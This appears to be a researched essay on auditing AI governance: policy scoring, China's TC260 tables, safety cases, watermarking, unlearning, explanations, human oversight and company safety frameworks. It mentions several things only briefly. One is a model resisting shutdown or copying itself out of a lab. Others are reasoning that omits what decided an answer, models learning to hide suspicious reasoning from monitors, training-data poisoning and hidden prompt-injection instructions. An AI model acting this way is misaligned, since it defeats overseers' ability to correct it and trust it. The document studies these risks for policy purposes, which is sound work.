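A single analyst scored 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 subcategories of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it had specific provisions for it, and 3 if enforcement backed those provisions. The average score was 0.64.

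That sounds alarming, but an average over every combination penalises specialisation. Imagine that each of the 21 instruments dealt fully with a different risk, scoring 3, and ignored the other 28. Twenty-one of the 29 risks would then have enforceable rules, yet the average would be

(21 × 3) ÷ (21 × 29) ≈ 0.10.

A voluntary framework also cannot score above 2, however good its safeguards, because the top score requires enforcement. A better summary would give, for each risk, the highest score any instrument achieves and who that instrument binds. The exercise's list of eleven subcategories with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments is closer to this.

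Even that finding needs checking, because some of the eleven are safeguards rather than risks, such as "deceptive alignment monitoring". A low score there shows that few instruments require this monitoring, but they may address deception by other means. The analyst published the scores with supporting excerpts, so others can challenge them. However, one person chose the instruments and assigned every score, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers like the alpha in the line-by-line audits.

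CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a much larger project by MIT and CSET, which has mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of risks. A larger sample can show more reliably which risks legislators write about, but not whether the measures they chose have any effect.

### Testing a row of China's table

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a full table of this kind in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The table links 26 risks to technical measures and to broader governance measures. Every risk has at least one technical measure, and each of the 21 technical measures appears beside at least one risk.

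One row covers the abuse of AI for cyberattacks, which the framework says includes using AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The only technical measure in that row is a mechanism to "prevent model from being interfered and tampered during operation". This protects the model from attackers, but it would not stop a criminal who asks the model for a phishing email without tampering with it.

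The measure's stated purpose is "to ensure reliable outputs", and a well-written phishing email is a reliable output. It would stop some attackers if "interfered" is read generously to include tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The governance column is more relevant because it calls for tiered management of AI applications, and the text on that measure mentions preventing abuse. However, the same entry applies to all 13 application risks, from cyberattacks to filter bubbles, so it doesn't tell a developer what to do about phishing.

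The framework already contains a better measure. Under 4.2.2(a), developers should cut features that people might abuse, and the table links this measure to the misuse of dual-use technology, which includes designing cyber weapons. The same danger therefore appears in two rows with different safeguards, and TC260 could have fixed the weaker row by adding a reference to 4.2.2(a).

Some ticks also seem to be there mainly to fill the table. Measure 4.1.2(f) requires companies to follow rules on cross-border data flows and export controls. The table matches it only to the risk of improper content and poisoning in training data, though following export rules would do little to keep poisoned data out.

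The row on AI becoming uncontrollable lists only one technical measure, emergency controls for systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. These controls would not cover an experimental model that copied itself out of a laboratory.

TC260 replaced this version in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, describes a similar structure with more detail, a new category for wider social effects and five levels of risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the new version also warns that defects in open-source models can spread to products built on them, and that criminals can use these models to train malicious ones. The proposed countermeasure, strengthening assessment of how security flaws spread, addresses the defects but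 would do almost nothing about criminals, who want their malicious models to work well. Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open-source risks "unsatisfying".

For loss of control, the new version suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These are more specific than the earlier emergency measures, but a company would still have to show that its off switch works on a model that is trying to avoid being shut down. The framework is not binding, but its gaps may still matter because TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards within about four months of the first version.

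A catalogue of controls written for auditors can have the opposite weakness, giving clear steps without making clear what danger they address. Control AIS-11 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is to "Establish security boundaries for agents", which are models that can take actions such as running code. The auditor has to check whether the model can act as an agent, inspect its guardrails and review its documentation. But the control itself doesn't specify whether the boundary should stop an agent from reading customers' files, spending money or installing software, and each of these needs a different boundary. The neighbouring guidance on checking a model's outputs is easier to apply because it names dangers such as "excessive agency", where a system can do more than its task requires.

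### Safety cases

A traceability table can be accurate in every cell without showing that the controls are sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a version of this problem in xAI's policy, saying that the listed safeguards "do not correlate" with the company's own risk threshold. The policy lists what xAI does without explaining why those measures should keep the model within that threshold.

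A safety case supplies the missing reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required them. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For the pathogen filter, the main claim might be that releasing the model would give novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The argument could run as follows:

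1. Every answer passes through the filter, including answers to business customers. The evidence is a map of the company's systems and a sample of logs.
2. Specialist testers get a usable answer in fewer than 2 of 200 attempts. The evidence is the test report.
3. The testers are at least as skilled and persistent as the novices the company is worried about. The evidence is their qualifications and the hours they spent.
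4. If someone finds a new way past the filter, the company will notice and fix it before the person can learn much. The evidence is its record with earlier bypasses.

A traceability table would show all of this as one tick, but writing it out gives a critic four claims to challenge. The third claim is probably the weakest, because a tester may have only two days, while a patient novice could have a year. If it fails, the good result under the second claim is no longer enough, and the company has to test for longer or find another safeguard. A developer could also argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge altogether. The filter would then matter much less, and the case would depend on tests of the model's abilities.

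Some AI companies have begun to use the idea of safety cases. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a section on them where it discusses models that might deceive their developers.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

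Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% were "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence did not realise how much remained undone. The safety case had the right structure, with a hazard log and a process for closing each entry, which made it easier to believe that somebody had done the analysis.

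AI developers have a similar incentive to treat the argument as a formality. A team that has spent months preparing a release tends to look for evidence that the model is safe, and a long document with hundreds of references can discourage a reviewer from looking for the one weak claim. Safety cases could then be worse than a plain table, because an empty cell is easy to see.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong, and to make them short, proportionate and easy to understand. The people who operate the system would be closely involved in writing them. These changes answer much of the criticism, since the Nimrod's safety case failed largely because nobody finished it or read it critically. They would not help with a hazard that nobody knows how to assess, which is a bigger problem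 for AI than it was for a fuel leak. An AI developer can at least mark a claim about such a hazard as open, have a reviewer outside the release team challenge the argument, and refuse to release the model while any claim the argument depends on is open.

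## Techniques credited with more than they can do

Many claims in a safety case depend on what some technique can do, and the people who write frameworks often credit a technique with more than researchers have shown. They can overclaim in four ways, which the pathogen filter illustrates:

- The technique does not exist in usable form. A developer promises a filter with a mathematical proof that it has no gaps.
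- It works only in narrower conditions than stated. A developer claims that the filter protects every user but has tested it only in English.
- Its effect is weaker than stated. A policy credits the filter with "preventing" misuse when it stops seven attempts in ten.
- Its effect does not last. The filter stopped nearly everything at launch, but a year later people have found ways round it.

A company that has no usable technique must withdraw the claim or relabel it as a research goal. If it has a technique but overstates what it can do, it can usually keep the technique and correct the claim by adding the conditions under which the technique works, its measured effect or the date of the next test. The company also has a legal reason to make the correction, since a misleading safety claim can expose it to liability.

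### Marking and detecting AI-generated content

AI companies such as OpenAI pledged to put what The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) calls a "tamperproof" marker in each fake video. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act sets a more cautious standard. It requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read and make sure people can detect that it is AI-generated, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December.

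A company can mark a picture in two main ways. It can attach metadata, a signed note inside the file that records where the picture came from. Anyone can check the signature, but many apps strip metadata when a user uploads a picture. The company can also add a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can find but people don't notice.

Text has no pixels, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a well-known 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary in two before each token (a word or part of a word), and the model leans slightly towards one part. Suppose the parts are equal. Ordinary writing then uses the favoured half about 50% of the time, and marked text might use it 60% of the time. For a text of *T* tokens, the detector computes

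z = (favoured tokens − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce.

| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | Less than 1 in a billion |

A watermark that works well on a long report is therefore nearly useless on a short post. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary guide to meeting Article 50, accounts for this by requiring watermarks on plain text only above 200 tokens. It also lets companies restrict the text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead. For pictures, audio and video, signatories generally have to use both metadata and a watermark, since no single technique meets all four of the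 law's requirements. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

Image watermarks have improved a great deal. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (*SynthID-Image*, 2025) tested a version of Google DeepMind's watermark that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and put them through 30 common kinds of editing. The detector, set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, found 99.98% of the marks, while the best rival found 90.62%. With each edit at its most severe setting, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. The company was testing its own product, but the result is good enough to call the watermark "robust" to ordinary editing of photographs.

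The evidence does not justify calling watermarks "tamperproof". *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can still deliberately remove, forge or degrade them, and that defences lag behind the attacks. Even a 0.1% false alarm rate can be too high. If a newspaper checks 100,000 readers' photographs and 100 of them carry the watermark, the detector will find all or nearly all of those 100 but also flag about 100 unmarked ones, so about half of its alarms will be false.

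The larger gap in watermarking is adoption. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labels in 8%. That was before the law applied, and the share has probably risen since. Platforms also have to tell viewers about the mark. When the Washington Post uploaded a fake video to eight social apps, only one told users that it was fake. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 test posts in autumn 2025 and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and the results were still inconsistent.

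Some of these failures would happen however good the mark was. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for news media, explains that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because those three platforms do not read the metadata field that Meta uses. A software update could fix that. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027, and to offer a detector free of charge, with limited exceptions for smaller companies. Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies, according to one of its headlines from August 2026.

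Article 50(2) itself escapes the charge of overclaiming because of the words "as far as this is technically feasible". In guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explains that a company need not use a technique that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. Feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, so a start-up can't argue that its engineers are too busy, although it can argue that a method costs too much for what it achieves. An auditor will have more trouble with the pass mark. Bontcheva and colleagues require "low error rates" without giving a number, let companies test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and attach no quantitative measure to effectiveness. A company could supply the missing content itself:

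> We mark every image our generator produces. In our latest test, on the date shown, our detector found 99.9% of marked images after common edits and wrongly flagged 1 unmarked image in 1,000. A determined person may be able to remove the mark. An image without our mark may still be AI-generated.

The last sentence matters most, because a reader who takes a missing watermark as proof that a picture is real would be worse off than one who had never heard of them.

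### Machine unlearning

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person obtain, in some circumstances, "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". California amended its privacy law in 2024 to make clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. Neither law names a technique for erasure. Suppose a chatbot has learned a woman's home address from a web page, and she asks the developer to erase it. The developer can easily delete the page from its files, but the model has no entry for her address to delete, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numbers.

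Retraining the model without the page would certainly work, but it would mean repeating the whole training run for one address. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This can fully erase a record from a small model that sorts insurance claims. The largest language models do not work by such votes, and splitting the data tends to make the result less accurate.

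For those models, developers use approximate unlearning. They train the finished model a little further to suppress the unwanted material, while rehearsing everything else so that the model stays useful. The model stops giving the address but may still contain it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models treated with methods that try to preserve usefulness retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the same models at lower numerical precision, which companies routinely do to run a model more cheaply, the figure rose to 83%. The further training had made only small changes to the model's numbers, and rounding undid many of them.

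Developers have also tried unlearning as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect is even less durable in these models. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. A framework that credits unlearning with "removing" dangerous knowledge from such a model therefore overstates how long the effect lasts.

Leaving the material out of the training data from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the material. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt. The models were small by current standards, and Bengio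 and colleagues caution that developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful document in a very large dataset. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

Filtering does nothing for the woman whose address is already in the model. A promise to her that the evidence would support might read:

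> Within 30 days, we will delete the page from our training data and block answers that contain your address. We will leave the page out of every model we begin training after that. Our current model may retain traces of it, and we will retest the block each time we change or compress the model.

A regulator may not accept unlearning as erasure. In that case, the developer must retrain the model or withdraw it, and it is better for everyone to know this than to rely on a claim that the data has been "unlearned".

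### Explanations of individual decisions

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Whether a company can provide these explanations depends heavily on the kind of model.

A traditional credit scorecard adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, so listing the points explains the score. For more complex models, companies often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose the average loan applicant scores 60 and Ana scores 30. If the company puts only her income into the model and leaves everything else at the average, the score is 50. With only her debts, it is also 50. With both, it is 30. Her income lowers the score by 10 points if it goes in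 first and by 20 if it goes in second, an average of 15, and her debts lower it by the other 15.

The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on a comparison group that the company chose. If Ana were compared with successful applicants instead of all applicants, each factor's share of her result would probably change. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2022 that popular explanation methods often identify different factors as the most important in the same decision, and that practitioners had no agreed way to choose between them.

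Language models can write out their reasons, but these can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a hint at the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so a person who read only the reasoning would usually not have learned what had decided the answer.

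Researchers can also look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so no company could promise such an explanation for every loan it refuses.

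All three of those models are now well over a year old, and later work is more encouraging about using written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* and found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches misbehaviour much better than one that sees only its actions and answers. Reasoning can therefore give a useful warning even when it does not fully explain what the model did. The advantage may not last, because training a model on feedback about its reasoning can lead it to leave out the suspicious steps, as Bengio and colleagues note.

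A more modest kind of explanation is already feasible for Ana. The company can tell her that the model would have approved the loan if her debts had been €4,000 lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again with that one change, several times if its answers vary. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. A company could therefore replace "our decisions are fully explainable" with "we will tell each refused applicant one change that would have reversed the decision, and we will test it on the model first". This does not show that the rule is fair. If the model penalises people for their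 postcode, the explanation will tell Ana only that it would have approved her at a different address.

### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be built so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The main difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article requires companies to help overseers stay aware of this bias, but being aware of a bias does little to remove it.

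In a typical arrangement, the system makes a recommendation and a person accepts or overrides it. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *o* the share of correct recommendations that the person wrongly overrides. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

A human reviewer can make a system's final answers less accurate. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 4% of its correct answers. The error rate rises from 5% to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 6.8%. As systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to gain on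 tasks where people alone did better than the AI, and there are fewer such tasks every year.

Training is the usual remedy for automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison, but the planted errors still had a large effect on trained doctors. Doctors can also rush written cases more easily than real patients.

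Oversight can also weaken over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one of these growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, they would be least able to oversee the system after years of relying on it, when a hospital is most likely to assume that they can.

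With AI agents, speed is also a problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. This gives the user a real chance to stop a purchase or a deletion if the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

Airports have a good way to measure this kind of attention. Their X-ray machines insert fictional images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A company that uses AI to screen benefit claims could adopt the same method:

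> Each month, we will insert 100 recommendations we know are wrong into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers catch fewer than 80, or override more than 2% of correct recommendations, we will stop acting on the system's recommendations until reviewers meet both limits in a new test.

The company must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. The figures are only examples, but with figures like these an auditor could find that oversight is ineffective. That is nearly impossible when the only evidence is that a person clicked "approve".

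### Training data "free of errors"

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft of Article 10 set a standard for the data behind high-risk systems that no large dataset could meet. The wording changed during the negotiations:

| Version | Wording on errors and completeness |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "free of errors and complete" |
| Council position, December 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
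| Parliament position, June 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |

The final version also ties the standard to the system's intended purpose and requires data that are "sufficiently representative" instead of "representative". Parliament's wording was arguably the easiest to audit, because vetting is an action a person can record. The negotiators mostly kept the Council's phrase, which sets a goal but doesn't specify how hard a company must try to meet it.

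The first draft overstated what data cleaning can do. A company can remove duplicates, reject impossible values such as an age of 212, and have several people label each record. These steps find many errors but cannot show that none remain. Some records have no correct label, because reasonable people disagree about, for example, whether a comment is abusive.

Even small and heavily used datasets contain errors. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten of the best-known test sets in machine learning. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 5,700 questions from a multiple-choice test that AI companies had used for years to compare models. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions had errors, such as a wrong answer key or no correct option. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were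 faulty. Article 10 covers test sets like these as well as training sets, which can be millions of times larger, with far less checking per record.

An overall error rate can hide the errors that matter. Suppose 5% of the records in a hiring dataset concern disabled applicants. If 10.5% of those records and 0.5% of the rest are wrong, the overall error rate is only 1%. Deliberate errors are even harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when it receives particular prompts, apparently regardless of the model's size. A random sample of 3,000 documents from a collection of a billion would have less than one chance in 1,000 of including any of those 250.

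A company can still keep a promise about ordinary errors: "Before training, two people will independently check 3,000 randomly chosen records from each group of applicants that the system will assess. We will publish the error rate for each group and will not use the data if any rate is above 1%." This replaces "the best extent possible" with a specific limit. The company would need other controls against deliberate tampering, such as tracking where each document came from.

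### When a partial technique is worth requiring

Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by roughly 45%, according to American estimates, so more than half of those who would die without a belt would still die with one. People don't generally call seat belt laws an overclaim, because the laws require wearing a belt without guaranteeing survival.

A regulator could reasonably require image watermarks for general transparency. They cost little once a company has built them, and they work on ordinary pictures that nobody has tried to disguise, which make up much of what people share. They are less effective against a skilled forger, so they are a poor safeguard for an election. Human review of benefit decisions can also be worth having even if it catches only a third of the errors, as long as the agency does not assume it has caught the rest.

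A partial technique does harm when a developer drops other precautions because of it. If a developer releases a model's weights because it wrongly believes unlearning has removed the dangerous knowledge, the technique has made things worse, since the developer might otherwise have kept the weights private, and released copies cannot be recalled. An auditor can ask which decisions the developer would change if the technique turned out not to work. A modest effect may be enough if no decision would change, but the evidence has to be much stronger if the developer would not have released the model.

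Laws can sometimes usefully demand more than current techniques can do. In 1970 Congress required American car makers to cut certain exhaust pollutants by about 90% within five or six years, before they had a practical way to do it. The government postponed the deadlines more than once, but manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in the 1975 model year, and probably would not have done so as early without the law. The rule worked partly because inspectors could measure exhaust emissions, so no manufacturer could comply just by describing its engines as "clean to the best extent possible". The same approach might work for detecting marked images, where error rates are easy to measure. It would be much riskier for "removing" knowledge from a model, because a company could pass a weak test and stop working on the problem.

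### Adding a second safeguard

Developers often answer doubts about one technique by adding another, an approach called defence in depth. As with the output filter and the identity checks in the traceability table, the benefit depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Two safeguards that each miss 10% together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they fail on exactly the same requests. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two safeguards that each miss a share *p*, the share that both miss is

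*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With *p* at 10%, even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the joint figure from 1% to 3.7%.

Two filters trained on the same examples tend to share blind spots, and so do two people looking at the same screen. Under Article 14, at least two people must separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. If both first see a high-confidence match from the system, automation bias can mislead them in the same direction. Their judgments would be more independent if each compared the faces without knowing which one the system had selected.

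Some pairs of techniques do fail differently. Gowal and colleagues combined watermarks with fingerprinting, in which a company stores a compact description of each image it generates and later searches for a match. A watermark detector is more likely to miss an image, while a search is more likely to produce a false match. The benefit of using both depends on how the company combines the results. If it accepts a match from either method, it will miss fewer images but raise more false alarms. If it requires both to match, as Gowal and colleagues suggest to protect against forged marks, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more images.

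Repeated attempts weaken any such calculation. Bengio and colleagues report that when attackers could try ten times to make a model follow hidden malicious instructions, they succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success, because 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly 0.5. A company could therefore honestly report that its safeguards block 93% of attempts, even though about half of attackers who try ten times would succeed.

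An auditor can test the second safeguard on the requests the first one missed, instead of guessing how correlated their failures are. If the first misses 100 of 1,000 test requests and the second catches 90 of those 100, the two together miss 1% of the requests. If the second catches only 20, they miss 8%, no matter how well it did when the company tested it alone.

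## How specific company safety policies are

Before an auditor can test two safeguards together, the developer has to say which safeguards it uses and how well they must work. Company safety policies are seldom that specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%.

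The researchers worked at SaferAI, the French non-profit that also built the models of cyberattack risk. Their criteria come from an earlier SaferAI framework that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

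| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
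| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that adopts the best provision any of the twelve has for each criterion. Its lead is largest in governance, where it scores 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is also zero. Banks have employed such executives for decades, so a developer could hire one within months. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low mainly because companies haven't adopted existing practices, while risk analysis, where even the imaginary company scores only 39%, may need methods that nobody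 has developed yet.

All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Meta scores highest, at 22%, because it describes outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. No company combines the severity of an outcome with a probability, so a reader can't tell how likely the damage would have to be before Meta stopped.

Nine companies score zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and the other three get at most 10%. OpenAI had planned a dedicated workstream for this in the first version of its policy.

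Safeguards against losing control of a model have a median score of 6%. OpenAI has the highest score, at 30%. It lists what its safeguards should ensure, for example that a model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", but gives no measurable threshold. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches". This is an honest description of a research goal, but an auditor can't check whether the research makes anyone safer.

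### How far to trust the scores

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a company has made a commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts xAI among eleven companies whose policies cover the security of model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's security measures a score of zero because the company says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". They also report that no company sets a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, although xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries looks like one.

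The main limitation is that the researchers read companies' documents and did not examine what the companies do. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A company with careful engineers and a lawyer who advises against publishing much would score worse than it deserves.

The scores also don't measure whether a provision would work. Amazon gets the highest score for security measures, 74%, because it describes them over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. An auditor can use that detail to check the encryption, but the higher score doesn't mean Amazon's models are harder to steal than Google's.

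*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a broader assessment with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. Reading the policy isn't enough to grade some of the criteria, which cover how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the people who carry out the policy have the power to do so. Alaga and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could grade policies by survey, experts could revise their grades after a workshop, or auditors could use confidential records and interview key staff. They graded no real companies, and they concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. The 65 narrower criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they don't test whether a company can keep its promises.

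Other ratings combine policies with conduct. The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas, rates Google DeepMind above Meta. The website AI Lab Watch does too, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its commitments to modelling threats and monitoring released models are more detailed, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The broader ratings are probably more useful to an investor who wants to know which company is more careful, but the narrower scores are more useful to an auditor, who needs commitments to audit against.

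Any such score can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### What Anthropic changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in the policy's first year. In one, it finished testing three days late. In another, its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required between the tested model and a dangerous one. The company explained that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

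Anthropic failed to carry out a sound control when it tested late, but nobody could have implemented the buffer properly. Anthropic responded to both problems by changing the policy, removing the buffer and extending the testing interval to six months. Removing the buffer was reasonable, because keeping it would have meant pretending to measure something Anthropic couldn't measure. The three-day delay didn't require a longer interval, since a one-week grace period would have covered it. Anthropic's better argument for the longer interval is that its teams were prioritizing frequent testing over improving the tests.

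The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision. The table lists the main changes that narrowed or removed a commitment.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests go out of date and may miss new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
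| 2.2, May 2025 | Security at the third safety level, ASL-3, no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is more likely to come through tricking it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Some commitments become recommendations to the whole industry | One company that pauses alone may leave the least careful to set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive |

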